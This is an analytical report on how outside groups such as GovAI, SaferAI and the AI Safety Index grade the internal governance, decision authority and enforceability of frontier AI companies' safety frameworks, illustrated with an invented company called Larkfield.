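# Grading the internal governance and enforceability of frontier AI safety frameworks

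## Safety frameworks and the questions governance criteria ask

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Companies began publishing these frameworks in 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that twelve companies published or updated one during 2025 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Most frameworks cover models that help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models with advanced hacking skills, and models that act with a high degree of autonomy. Companies write the frameworks themselves, and several outside groups now grade them. The grading criteria cover which risks a company addresses and how it tests for them, as well as governance, meaning who makes decisions, who checks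 them and who is accountable for the results.

Most frameworks are built around if-then rules. Under a typical rule, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must add stronger security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. Somebody has to judge whether the tests show what they seem to show and whether the safeguards are good enough. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Governance criteria are about the people who make these judgments.

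### From a request to a commitment

In 2023 the UK government asked frontier companies to publish their AI safety policies, and issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* as a supporting document. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China.

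*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, commits its signatories to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and to explain how they will keep risks below them. If no safeguard can keep risks below the thresholds, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Much less of the text is about governance. Commitment VI covers internal accountability, including roles, responsibilities and enough resources. In commitment VIII, companies promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing whether they adhere to their frameworks, so a company can keep this commitment by stating that outsiders take no part. The text contains no penalty and names no body to verify compliance.

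Publishing a framework is the only promise in the text that anyone with a web browser can check, and at least a quarter of the sixteen original signatories missed the deadline. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had twelve published frameworks in March 2025, shortly after the French summit. Ten came from the original signatories, though xAI's was only a draft. Of the other six, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published none, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

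Industry guidance on what belongs in a framework is also weaker on governance than on other topics. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier developers, lists five components: risk identification, thresholds, assessment, mitigation and governance. According to the brief, frameworks "should" define clear thresholds, but they "may" list the company's commitments on internal compliance, to the extent feasible and where other governance materials do not already cover the matter. A company can therefore follow its own industry's guidance and still give a grader very little to read on internal compliance.

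### Four questions

One of four questions about a framework's governance is who holds decision authority, the power to make the final choice to train, deploy or withhold a model. In AI, the company that makes this decision usually also chooses the standard it has to meet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts this with American aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The paper also points out that outsiders know far less about decisions to use a new model inside the company than about public releases, although the most advanced systems often go into internal use first. A framework may therefore specify who decides on a public release but not who decides on internal use in the months before it.

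A separate question is whether any person or body other than the chief executive has blocking power, meaning the power to stop a deployment. Many people in a company may have a right to be heard on a release but no power to prevent it.

Graders also look at noncompliance, a company's failure to do what its own framework commits it to. They ask who would notice, whom that person could tell without risking their job, and what would happen next.

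The last question is whether the commitments hold under competition. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or deployment when the required safeguards are missing. A company loses most by keeping that promise when a rival is about to launch. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, list racing between developers among the forces that speed up deployment and cut investment in safety. The Seoul text has no exception for what competitors do, but an individual framework may include a competitor clause, which makes a safeguard, threshold or pause depend on the conduct of other developers.

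### One release, from test result to launch

These powers can be separated, as the example of an invented company, Larkfield, shows. Its framework contains the rule about biological weapons given above. Its evaluation team finds that untrained volunteers using the new model complete seven of ten stages in a harmless stand-in for a weapons protocol. The threshold is six, so the rule applies. The head of product, who wants to launch in ten days, has engineers build a filter that blocks dangerous answers. Testers get past the filter in three of a hundred attempts. Larkfield's framework requires "sufficient" safeguards but gives no figure.

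The risk team studies the results and gives its advice, which is to delay the release by three weeks. The chief executive reads the recommendation, hears that a rival will launch within days, and decides to release on schedule, with access limited to business customers. A month after launch, the board's risk committee exercises oversight by reviewing a summary and questioning the chief executive about it. The board could replace the chief executive, but under Larkfield's rules it does not approve launches. Half a year later, an internal auditor audits the records to check whether the testers attacked the version that Larkfield shipped, whether the recommendation reached the chief executive before the approval, and whether the limit on access held.

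Four parties examined the release, but only the chief executive could have stopped it. If Larkfield's framework also required the chief risk officer's signature before any launch, the officer could block a release, at least on paper. The strength of that power would depend on whether the chief executive could dismiss the officer and appoint a more obliging one, which the added rule doesn't specify.

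Corporate risk managers commonly describe such roles using the three lines model. In the Institute of Internal Auditors' (IIA) version, the first line runs the business and is responsible for managing its risks. The second line provides expertise and challenges how the first line manages those risks. Both are part of management. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and answers to the governing body, usually the board. In July 2026, the IIA replaced its earlier paper on the model with a new statement, included in its *Statements of Position*. According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), the core structure is unchanged.

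The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary guide to meeting the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, divides responsibility in nearly the same way and gives examples of suitable office-holders.

| Role | At Larkfield | Place in the three lines model | Examples in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning the risk | Head of product | First line | Head of Research, Head of Product |
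| Challenging and advising | Risk team | Second line | Chief Risk Officer; Vice President, Safety & Security Framework |
| Auditing | Internal auditor | Third line | Chief Audit Executive, Head of Internal Audit |
| Overseeing | Board's risk committee | Governing body | Risk committee, audit committee |

Larkfield's chief executive has no row in the table because the role sits at the top of management, above both those who own the risk and those who challenge them. This is the weak point of the second line. The IIA holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", however a company draws its reporting lines. The Code prevents the crudest conflict of interest by barring the executive who monitors risk from also running research or product development. But its measure on responsibilities gives none of the four roles an express power to stop a release, so a company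 could fill every row of the table and still let one person decide whether to launch.

It is also unclear how much the three lines model achieves at companies that adopt it. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out who would sit in each line at an AI company and looked for evidence that the model reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of respondents said their organisation followed the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The better evidence concerns internal audit alone, and some of it is weak. For example, in one survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units.

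Critics of the three lines of defence model, cited by Schuett, say that first-line staff have often had incentives to put profit ahead of caution. Second-line staff may lack the skill to challenge them, or may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show. Several layers of checking can also create a false sense of security, because everybody assumes that somebody else is in charge. Schuett still favours the model for AI companies, on grounds of plausibility, and thinks how a company implements it matters more than whether it has it. That seems right, but it makes grading harder, because an organisation chart can show that the three lines exist but not how well they work.

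### Paper, practice and enforcement

Suppose Larkfield's framework requires, on paper, that the filter be running at launch. Staff followed the rule in practice if the filter was running on the version customers used. The rule is enforceable to the degree that, if the filter had been off, someone could have found out and imposed a consequence. That person or body might be a board that can remove the chief executive, or a regulator, now that a few laws penalize companies for breaching their own frameworks.

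A company may follow an unenforceable rule because its leaders believe in it, then stop when the leaders or the market change. It may also follow a rule faithfully to no effect. Schuett describes risk practices that look good on paper but fail in use, for instance because a company relies on a single list of risks or overlooks that people may deliberately bypass a safeguard. A company may also break its promises. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

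Each of these requires different evidence. Anyone can read a published rule, but an examiner needs dated memos, test logs, incident records and interviews to learn whether staff follow it. The Code similarly treats anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people use, as signs of a healthy risk culture. Documents are only partial evidence of enforceability, since they can show who may dismiss whom and which statute applies, but not whether a board would use its powers.

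Most grading schemes, including the Centre for the Governance of AI's rubric, SaferAI's scores and the AI Safety Index, rely largely on what companies publish. A high mark for governance therefore mostly reflects good drafting. Marks can also understate the quality of a company's governance. The Frontier Model Forum's brief allows for compliance rules that sit in other governance materials, and if those are unpublished, a company with sound internal controls and a terse framework will score badly.

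Outside checks could correct both errors, but Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that external assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks "so far remain limited". They say this is partly because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist. They cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments that found uneven fulfilment, and expect adherence to vary between companies and between areas of risk. They also list an open gap in the evidence on how far companies are meeting their commitments and what hinders them.

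Gomez and colleagues reached a similar finding two months earlier from the perspective of corporate auditing. Developers commissioned outside work, such as tests of dangerous capabilities and security certifications, but there was little evidence that it covered governance or compliance with safety frameworks. Cost is a weak justification for this gap, because Gomez and colleagues rated governance audits cheaper and less disruptive to releases than audits of models or the technical systems around them. They also expected the findings of governance audits to stay valid longest, because decision rights and escalation paths change more slowly than models.

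## The GovAI rubric: compliance and empowerment as grades

The earliest of the three schemes is a rubric from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed it in September 2024 in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. It has seven criteria. Credibility and robustness concern whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company is likely to follow it, and transparency and external scrutiny concern how well outsiders can judge both. Graders assess the criteria using 21 narrower indicators and give each criterion a letter from A (gold standard) to F (substandard).

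The rubric covers internal governance mostly under compliance and empowerment. Compliance has four indicators: ownership (whether particular people are responsible for carrying out the commitments), incentives (whether people gain by keeping the commitments and lose by breaking them), monitoring (whether the company checks that it is keeping them) and oversight (whether someone above the people doing the work holds them to account). Empowerment has two indicators, access to resources and autonomy, which cover whether the responsible people have the means and the independence to do the job.

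A compliance grade is therefore closer to a prediction of whether a company will keep its commitments than a judgment of whether it has. A company that has kept every commitment so far could still deserve a D if it did so only because one conscientious manager kept checking. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) use "compliance" differently, since their compliance review examines whether a company has done what its framework says.

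### What a grader would need to see

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence a reviewer might use into four tiers. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence includes process documents and approval emails. Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff or following a piece of work from start to finish, and technical evidence comes from test results, system logs and the models themselves. A published framework is structural evidence, which may not reveal gaps in compliance on its own.

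Ownership is the easiest of the six indicators to grade from documents, because a grader can check whether the framework assigns a task to someone. The grader would still want to compare the organisation chart with the approval emails, in case someone other than the assigned person has been making the decisions. The best documents for grading oversight are board minutes, which can show whether directors received a report and whether they asked for changes, but companies rarely share them with outsiders.

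Monitoring is well suited to a checklist. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning each commitment into an objective and then into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. In their invented example, the objective is that a safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, stays accurate after launch. The controls include two designated monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. A reviewer then tests a random set of controls. A grader would learn much more from this than from a framework's promise to "monitor compliance".

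Incentives are harder to grade. A framework can state that breaches lead to discipline, but a grader would need bonus terms, promotion decisions and disciplinary records to learn whether a manager who delays a launch loses money as a result. Grading access to resources would require figures for budgets, headcount and computing time, and the testers' own view of whether they had long enough. To grade autonomy, a grader would want the responsible officer's terms of appointment and dismissal and, above all, a record of what happened when the officer disagreed with management.

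### Grading Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, publishes this passage on governance:

> The Chief Risk Officer is responsible for implementing this framework and advises the Chief Executive before every major deployment. The Chief Risk Officer will have the resources the role requires and may take concerns directly to the board's risk committee. All staff must follow this framework, and we may take disciplinary action where appropriate. Internal audit checks compliance once a year and reports to the risk committee.

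The rubric gives letters to criteria, not to indicators, but grading the indicators one at a time makes the reasoning easier to follow.

| Indicator | Grade | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | B | One officer answers for the whole framework, but nobody for the tests or the safeguards | Text |
| Incentives | D | Discipline is optional and there is no mention of pay | Mostly guesswork |
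| Monitoring | B | Independent check on a fixed schedule, though possibly months after a launch | Text for the schedule, guesswork for the quality |
| Oversight | C | The committee receives audit findings but has no stated duty to act on them | Text for the reporting line, guesswork for its use |
| Access to resources | C | A promise with no budget, headcount or computing time attached | Guesswork |
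| Autonomy | D | Direct line to the committee, but no protection against dismissal | Text for the line, guesswork for the rest |

The text fully supports only the grade for ownership. The C for resources is close to arbitrary, because the passage would read the same whether the Chief Risk Officer had two staff or forty. The D for incentives could be too high or too low. It is too high if the head of product's bonus depends on launch dates. If Larkfield withholds bonuses from managers who skip a required test but hasn't published this, the company deserves something like a B.

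A grader has to decide whether to count unpublished practice. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the study behind SaferAI's scores, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored only the framework and chose criteria covering practices they think companies should document publicly. Under that rule, Larkfield keeps its D for incentives whatever the bonus terms are. The D is a fair judgement of the document but a weak basis for predicting whether Larkfield's staff will comply, which is what the GovAI criterion is meant to predict.

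### Survey, Delphi study or audit

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung suggest three ways of applying their rubric, including a survey and a Delphi study. In a survey, experts grade the framework separately and an organiser pools the results. This is quick, and the spread of grades shows where the experts disagree. In a Delphi study, a panel grades the framework over several rounds. After each round, the panellists see an anonymised summary of the group's grades and reasons, and can revise their own.

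Discussion of this kind helps when graders interpret a sentence differently, such as when they disagree about whether "we may take disciplinary action where appropriate" creates any incentive. It helps much less when the facts are missing. Ten panellists could start with grades from B to F for Larkfield's resources and converge on C by the third round without learning anything more about the budget. The narrower spread would make the grade look better supported than it was.

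An audit gives an examiner access to records and people inside the company. Alaga and colleagues consider audits especially useful for assessing compliance and empowerment, and Larkfield's grades illustrate why. An auditor could eliminate most of the guesswork in an afternoon by reading the bonus plan, the risk team's budget and the Chief Risk Officer's contract. It would take longer to establish whether the risk committee acts on what it hears.

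Auditors depend on staff being candid, but the conditions that deserve a low grade also make staff less likely to be. Homewood and colleagues describe staff who keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. They also cite a study in which employees acted dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward, and suggest that deploying a model could be such a reward. At a company where everyone's shares rise with each launch, staff may therefore describe incentives to an auditor more favourably than the facts support. Private interviews and anonymous surveys reduce the problem. An auditing firm that wants to keep a large client also has a reason to be lenient.

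### Two years without a report card

Nobody seems to have published grades from the rubric. Stelling and colleagues list it among works that propose criteria "without applying them". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026), a study of how companies change their frameworks, still refers to it as a proposal. No revised version of the GovAI paper has been posted since 13 September 2024.

Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, wrote that experts had given existing frameworks low grades, citing the rubric and the 2024 edition of the AI Safety Index. The Index did grade companies, but the rubric only provides criteria for grading them, so it doesn't support a claim that any company did badly.

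The rubric's ideas have had more influence than the rubric itself. The closest thing to its survey method in regular use is the expert panel that awards letter grades for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), though the panel uses different criteria. Schuett also worked with Homewood and other co-authors on how an outside compliance review could run, which develops the audit option in far more detail. SaferAI broke governance into finer criteria and scored twelve frameworks against them.

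Stelling and colleagues chose finer criteria because they think broad ones, such as robustness, identify an important property without specifying which practices would satisfy it. They expect that a framework scoring well on their 65 criteria would also do well on the GovAI rubric, but this remains a guess because there are no GovAI grades to compare. They acknowledge that their own method gives credit for having a process, however poor the process is. A company can score for committing to an outside audit and then hire an auditor who lacks expertise or independence. Broad criteria have an advantage here, because an expert grading "autonomy" has more freedom to say that an officer whom the chief executive can dismiss at will isn't autonomous. However, another expert may disagree, and the rubric provides no way to decide between them.

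### Blurred middles and missing weights

Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that applying the rubric involves subjective judgement and that graders may struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart. This is hardest in the middle of the scale. Most people can recognise a framework with no monitoring, but a grader could easily defend either a B or a C for Larkfield's annual audit. SaferAI's researchers had the same difficulty with their percentage scale. They used small steps near the ends and wide ones in the middle, but still found the boundary between "partially addressed" (25 per cent) and "moderately addressed" (50 per cent) not entirely clear.

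Zhu's study offers some indirect evidence of how much a middle category reduces agreement between graders. Zhu classed each change to a framework as announced, partly announced or silent, depending on whether the company's own account of the revision identified it. Two language models then recoded a sample. They matched Zhu's codes 76 per cent of the time on the three-way choice, and 94 per cent when they only had to separate silent changes from the rest. Part of that gain is automatic, because fewer categories leave fewer ways to disagree. But almost all the disagreements were between "announced" and "partly announced", and telling those apart is simpler than judging whether a risk officer has enough autonomy.

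One remedy is to describe the middle grades more fully. Homewood and colleagues adapt a five-level maturity scale from internal auditing, on which a process is "reactive" if staff carry it out inconsistently and nobody has formalised it. It is "repeatable" once the company has documented it, and "defined and managed" once staff carry it out consistently and measure how well it works. Larkfield's auditors could be at any of these levels, but two graders with access to their files would at least look for the same things. The scale doesn't help much without that access, because a framework seldom contains enough detail to place a process on it.

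The rubric also sets no weights for the indicators, so graders who agree on every indicator can still disagree on the criterion. Larkfield's four compliance indicators earned B, D, B and C, which average slightly above C. A grader who believes bad incentives will defeat any amount of auditing would give a D. Another might leave incentives out because the text has so little on them, and the remaining three grades average closer to B. The overall compliance grade could therefore be B, C or D, even if every grader reads the text correctly.

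### What the six indicators leave out

None of the six indicators directly covers whether a named person or body can block a release. Autonomy comes closest, and a thoughtful grader might raise Larkfield's D if the Chief Risk Officer had to approve each launch instead of advising on it. But an adviser whom nobody can dismiss would also earn a high grade for autonomy, even though the chief executive could ignore the advice. Oversight doesn't cover this power either, since Larkfield's board has oversight but doesn't approve launches. The omission matters in practice because Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks they read were unclear about who has the final decision or a right of veto.

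Now suppose Larkfield adds two sentences to its passage: "The Chief Executive may amend this framework at any time. We may relax a safeguard if another developer releases a comparable model without it." The officer still owns the framework, internal audit checks compliance every year, and the committee receives its report. All six grades can stay the same, even though the company can now release itself from any commitment.

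Companies' past amendments suggest that the power to amend deserves its own grade. Zhu compared successive versions of frameworks from seven companies and found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75 per cent, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. When companies published accounts of their revisions, they omitted or only vaguely indicated 64 per cent of material changes, including additions. The figure was 71 per cent for commitments on governance, security and safeguards combined. The exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern because a language model did much of the first coding and no human other than Zhu checked it independently.

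A grade can become outdated when a company revises its framework. Zhu recommends that graders state which version they scored and score again after each revision. A version number may not be enough to identify the text. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file with altered text under the same label or at the same address, two of them with material changes, so graders would do better to keep a copy of the text they score.

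A grader could penalise Larkfield's other new sentence, the competitor clause, under credibility, because a framework with such an exit may not keep risks acceptable even if everyone follows it. The clause would not affect the grades for compliance and empowerment, which could even be excellent. If a rival launched without the safeguard and Larkfield then dropped its own, the staff would have complied fully with the framework, and an auditor would have to report that.

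## SaferAI's scores for risk governance in twelve frameworks

The GovAI rubric covers broad qualities such as autonomy, while SaferAI, a research organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, assesses specific practices. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI published scores for twelve frameworks on 65 criteria of this kind, and they have since revised the paper. The frameworks are from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

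The criteria build on an earlier paper, partly by the same people, that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria an aspirational benchmark, and the scores are accordingly low. Overall scores range from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. Governance makes up a quarter of the overall score, and the rest covers how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks. Governance scores range from 7 per cent (Cohere) to 49 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 20 per cent.

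Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best of the twelve frameworks' provisions for each criterion. It would score 75 per cent on governance, which is further above the median than in any other dimension. They suggest that this is because risk committees, risk officers and internal audit have a long history in banking and aviation, whereas analysing the risks of frontier AI may need methods that don't exist yet. If so, most companies could raise their governance scores without any research. But no company has worked under all of these provisions together, so the 75 per cent only shows that each one has been written.

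### How wording becomes a score

Graders score each practice from 0 per cent, if the framework never mentions it, to 100 per cent, if it is exemplary, with 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 per cent in between. One researcher scored the governance criteria first and two others reviewed the results. Each score comes with the quotations and reasoning behind it, so readers can check it.

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, used everything a company had made public. Stelling and colleagues now score only each company's framework, partly because the wider approach could favour large companies that publish a lot. A research paper may also describe something a company has since stopped doing, whereas a framework is a standing commitment.

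SaferAI scores only the text of a framework, so small changes in wording can lower a score considerably. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published SaferAI's governance scores for the five leading developers in July 2025, before two of them revised their frameworks. Google DeepMind's old framework named three internal councils that would review risk decisions, and the company scored 90 per cent for having a committee that advises management. Its next version referred only to an "appropriate governance function", and the score fell to 10 per cent. xAI's score for external auditors fell from 50 to 10 per cent after it replaced a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outside testers unredacted publications.

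Google DeepMind's lower score is fair because outsiders can no longer tell from the framework which body is supposed to review a decision, though its councils may still meet as they did before.

### Six parts of governance

The governance dimension has 20 criteria in six parts. The medians below follow from the scores that Stelling and colleagues gave on individual criteria.

| Part | Weight | What a framework should describe | Median | Highest score |
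|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | An owner for each risk, a management risk committee, rules for go/no-go decisions, steps after an incident | 29% | G42, 54% |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | An executive risk officer, an advisory committee, a central risk team, people who can challenge management, systems for tracking and reporting risk | 14% | OpenAI, 48% |
| Audit | 20% | Internal audit, external auditors | 11% | G42, 58% |
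| Board oversight | 20% | A board committee for risk, a further body outside the board | 2.5% | Anthropic, 50% |
| Culture | 10% | Commitment from leaders, training and drills, ways to speak up | 18% | Anthropic, 63% |
| Transparency | 5% | Public reporting on risks and governance, sharing with industry and government | 37% | Anthropic and G42, 72% |

Companies score highest on transparency, which has the least weight, and lowest on board oversight. Scores on some individual criteria are even lower, with a median of 0 per cent for both the management risk committee and the executive risk officer. Seven of the twelve companies score 0 per cent on internal audit, and Microsoft scores highest, at 50 per cent.

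The weights reflect the researchers' view of what matters. Internal audit is half of a part worth 20 per cent, so it accounts for 10 per cent of the governance score. An executive risk officer is one of six criteria in another part worth 20 per cent, so it accounts for about 3 per cent. Schuett's review gives some support for this ranking, because it found better evidence for internal audit than for the three lines model as a whole. But a different team could reasonably have given the officer more weight, particularly if the officer can refuse to approve a launch.

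The criterion on go/no-go decisions comes closest to assessing who has the authority to decide, and companies do comparatively well on it. Ten of the twelve score 50 per cent or more, and six score 75 per cent. The criterion requires a clear description of how the company makes these decisions and on what basis, which a framework can provide while leaving every decision to the chief executive. OpenAI is among the six companies scoring 75 per cent, though its framework makes company leadership responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risks. The high scores are a little hard to reconcile with the study's criticism that frameworks leave final decision and veto rights unclear, unless a description can score well without specifying who can veto a decision.

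None of the 20 governance criteria covers penalties for breaching a framework. Speak-up channels and audits help a company detect breaches, but no criterion corresponds to the GovAI rubric's question about incentives. The governance criteria also omit competitor clauses. SaferAI considers these in its risk analysis dimension, where it expects companies to justify their safeguards without reference to what rivals accept.

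### The score for board oversight

SaferAI scores board oversight on two equally weighted criteria: whether a board committee oversees risk decisions, and whether a body outside the board also does so. Anthropic scores 25 per cent for its board, which approves changes to the policy and receives reports but has no designated risk committee. It scores 75 per cent for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight roles. OpenAI scores 90 per cent for its board's safety committee and zero for oversight outside the board.

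- Anthropic: (0.5 × 25) + (0.5 × 75) = 50 per cent
- OpenAI: (0.5 × 90) + (0.5 × 0) = 45 per cent

Anthropic therefore leads on board oversight, but a ranking by blocking power would put OpenAI above it. In the texts that SaferAI scored, OpenAI's board could "reverse a decision" made by management. Anthropic's trust was consulted about changes to the policy and received reports before a deployment, which are useful but don't allow it to stop a launch.

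The order within this part also depends on an even split that would be hard to justify precisely. If the board criterion counted for 54 per cent of the part instead of 50, OpenAI would lead the part. If it counted for the whole part, Anthropic's governance score would fall from 49 to 44 per cent and OpenAI's would rise from 35 to 44, closing the 14-point gap between the two leading companies.

The even split has some merit. A chief executive may find it easier to win over a board alone than a board and a separate trust, and OpenAI's board may never use its power of reversal. Anthropic's text also included another possible way to block a release, because its Responsible Scaling Officer shared the final decision with the chief executive. SaferAI counted this provision, the most relevant one for blocking a release at Anthropic, under advice and challenge, where it accounts for only about 3 per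 cent of the governance score.

The invented company Larkfield would score well on these criteria because it has a risk officer, a yearly internal audit and a board committee, which few of the twelve real companies can match on paper. But none of these could have stopped its chief executive from overriding the risk team.

### High marks outside the leading companies

Microsoft, NVIDIA and G42 have some of the best governance provisions, though few people would name them as leaders in AI safety. Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Eight of those 16 are among the 20 governance criteria, and Microsoft, NVIDIA and G42 account for all eight.

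Microsoft scores highest on three of the governance criteria. Its framework assigns risk decisions to designated senior executives (75 per cent), describes its governance structure in the most detail (90 per cent) and is subject to the company's existing internal audit (50 per cent). Stelling and colleagues didn't score audit higher because the text doesn't make clear whether auditors would examine the AI risks and controls or only check whether staff followed the procedure. Microsoft's total score for governance is 25 per cent.

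NVIDIA scores 75 per cent for both risk culture and incident handling, thanks to regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of trouble. Its framework also mentions risk teams with the "authority and expertise to intervene". This is one of the few phrases in any of the twelve frameworks that suggests anyone below the chief executive has blocking power, although the framework doesn't specify which teams or what intervening involves. NVIDIA scores zero for audit and board oversight, which together make up 40 per cent of the governance score, and its governance score is 23 per cent.

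Naver, a South Korean internet company, ties with OpenAI at 90 per cent on the board criterion. Its framework gives the final decision to the board or the board's risk management committee. On paper this is a stronger check than OpenAI's, under which management decides and the board can overturn the decision. The provision accounts for 9 of the 18 points in Naver's governance score, and most of the company's other marks are 25 per cent or lower.

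Amazon scores 21 per cent and does not lead on any governance criterion, but its framework is more specific than most about who must be told of a problem. If a model crosses one of Amazon's thresholds, the evaluation team must report this to the head of the team that developed the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Stelling and colleagues gave this 50 per cent for reporting to management. Two of the three recipients work outside model development, so the development team can't keep the result to itself. The score covers only whether the recipients get the report, and they may have no power to act on it.

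G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has the second-highest governance score, 38 per cent. It is the only one of the twelve with a proper management risk committee, whose members are the general counsel, the head of technology risk and two executives in charge of responsible AI. It also promises "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework", which earned the top score for external audit. Both provisions scored 90 per cent.

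SaferAI contributed to writing G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, so the framework probably suits SaferAI's criteria even if the graders were scrupulous. Some of G42's marks look harsh, though. It got only 25 per cent for internal audit, for example, because its auditors would check compliance and not whether the controls work. The marks for speaking up are harder to understand. Microsoft, whose framework refers to existing channels for concerns, with anonymity and protection from retaliation, scored 75 per cent. G42, which promises that channels "will be established", that staff may report anonymously and that it will deal with reports promptly, scored 90 per cent.

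The connection has a modest effect on the headline figures. Without G42, the governance score for the composite of best provisions would fall from 75 to 70 per cent, mostly because no other company has more than the beginnings of a management risk committee. The median would fall from 20 to 18 per cent.

Stelling and colleagues offer two interpretations of the high scores outside the leading group. Leading developers may have something to learn from these companies, or companies with less advanced models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. An annual external audit is easy to promise for a company that rarely reaches a dangerous threshold. At a company that launches a frontier model every few months, auditors would have far more decisions to examine and more chances to find a breach.

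The scores don't show which reading is right, and the answer may differ between companies. Microsoft's text mostly refers to procedures that already existed for other purposes, so it probably describes real practices. G42's depends more on arrangements that have yet to be set up. Finding out would require checking whether the promised audits took place, the kind of follow-up Stelling and colleagues recommend.

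### How far to trust a score

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practice may be better or worse than its framework. They cite xAI as an example of worse practice. It had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

xAI's score for culture is a more striking case. At 58 per cent it is second only to Anthropic's, because the framework takes AI risk seriously in its language, raises the possibility of surveying employees about future developments and promises to protect whistleblowers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which looks at evidence beyond the framework, found no sign that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The two assessments are months apart and don't measure quite the same thing. Still, a reader who took 58 per cent as a description of life at the company would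 have been badly misled.

SaferAI gives credit for having a process, even a poor one. A risk committee that approves everything therefore scores as well as one that sometimes refuses approval, if their frameworks describe them equally well.

The scores also depend on the graders' judgement. Stelling and colleagues reviewed each other's scores until few disagreements remained, but they don't report how often independent graders would agree. Comparing their scores with those from July 2025 gives a rough indication. The study does not list Anthropic or OpenAI among the companies that revised their frameworks while it was under way, so differences between their two sets of scores probably come from graders reading the same text differently.

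Five of Anthropic's 20 governance scores changed by 25 points each, and at least five of OpenAI's changed by about as much, but none of Meta's did. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, so Anthropic's governance total rose by one point and OpenAI's fell by three. A score on a single criterion could therefore easily be one step too high or too low, while the totals are steadier. The order of Google DeepMind (12 per cent), Meta (15 per cent) and xAI (16 per cent) on governance means very little, but the gap between any of them and Anthropic is too wide for this sort of noise to explain.

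### Learning or accountability

Whether a low score is a criticism depends on the framework's purpose. A framework can help a company learn by recording its current approach and leaving room to change it. It can also let regulators, investors and the public hold the company to account by stating commitments specific enough for outsiders to check. Stelling and colleagues, who describe these two purposes, conclude that the frameworks they read are better suited to learning.

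A company that is still learning is often being honest when it writes that it "may" do something. Nobody knows yet which safeguards will work against models that don't exist, and a company that binds itself too early may have to keep a bad rule or break a public promise. Some critics argue that rigid commitments can also distort the assessment of risk. If crossing a threshold would force a pause, for example, the people running the tests have a reason to find that the model fell just short. SaferAI gives little credit for this flexibility, so its scores mainly measure how well a framework serves accountability.

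The case for flexibility is much stronger for technical thresholds than for governance. A company may not know how to measure whether a model could deceive its developers, but it knows who approves a launch and whether anyone else can block it. It can name a risk committee and decide who can dismiss the risk officer without a scientific advance, so uncertainty about AI does little to justify a framework that leaves these points vague.

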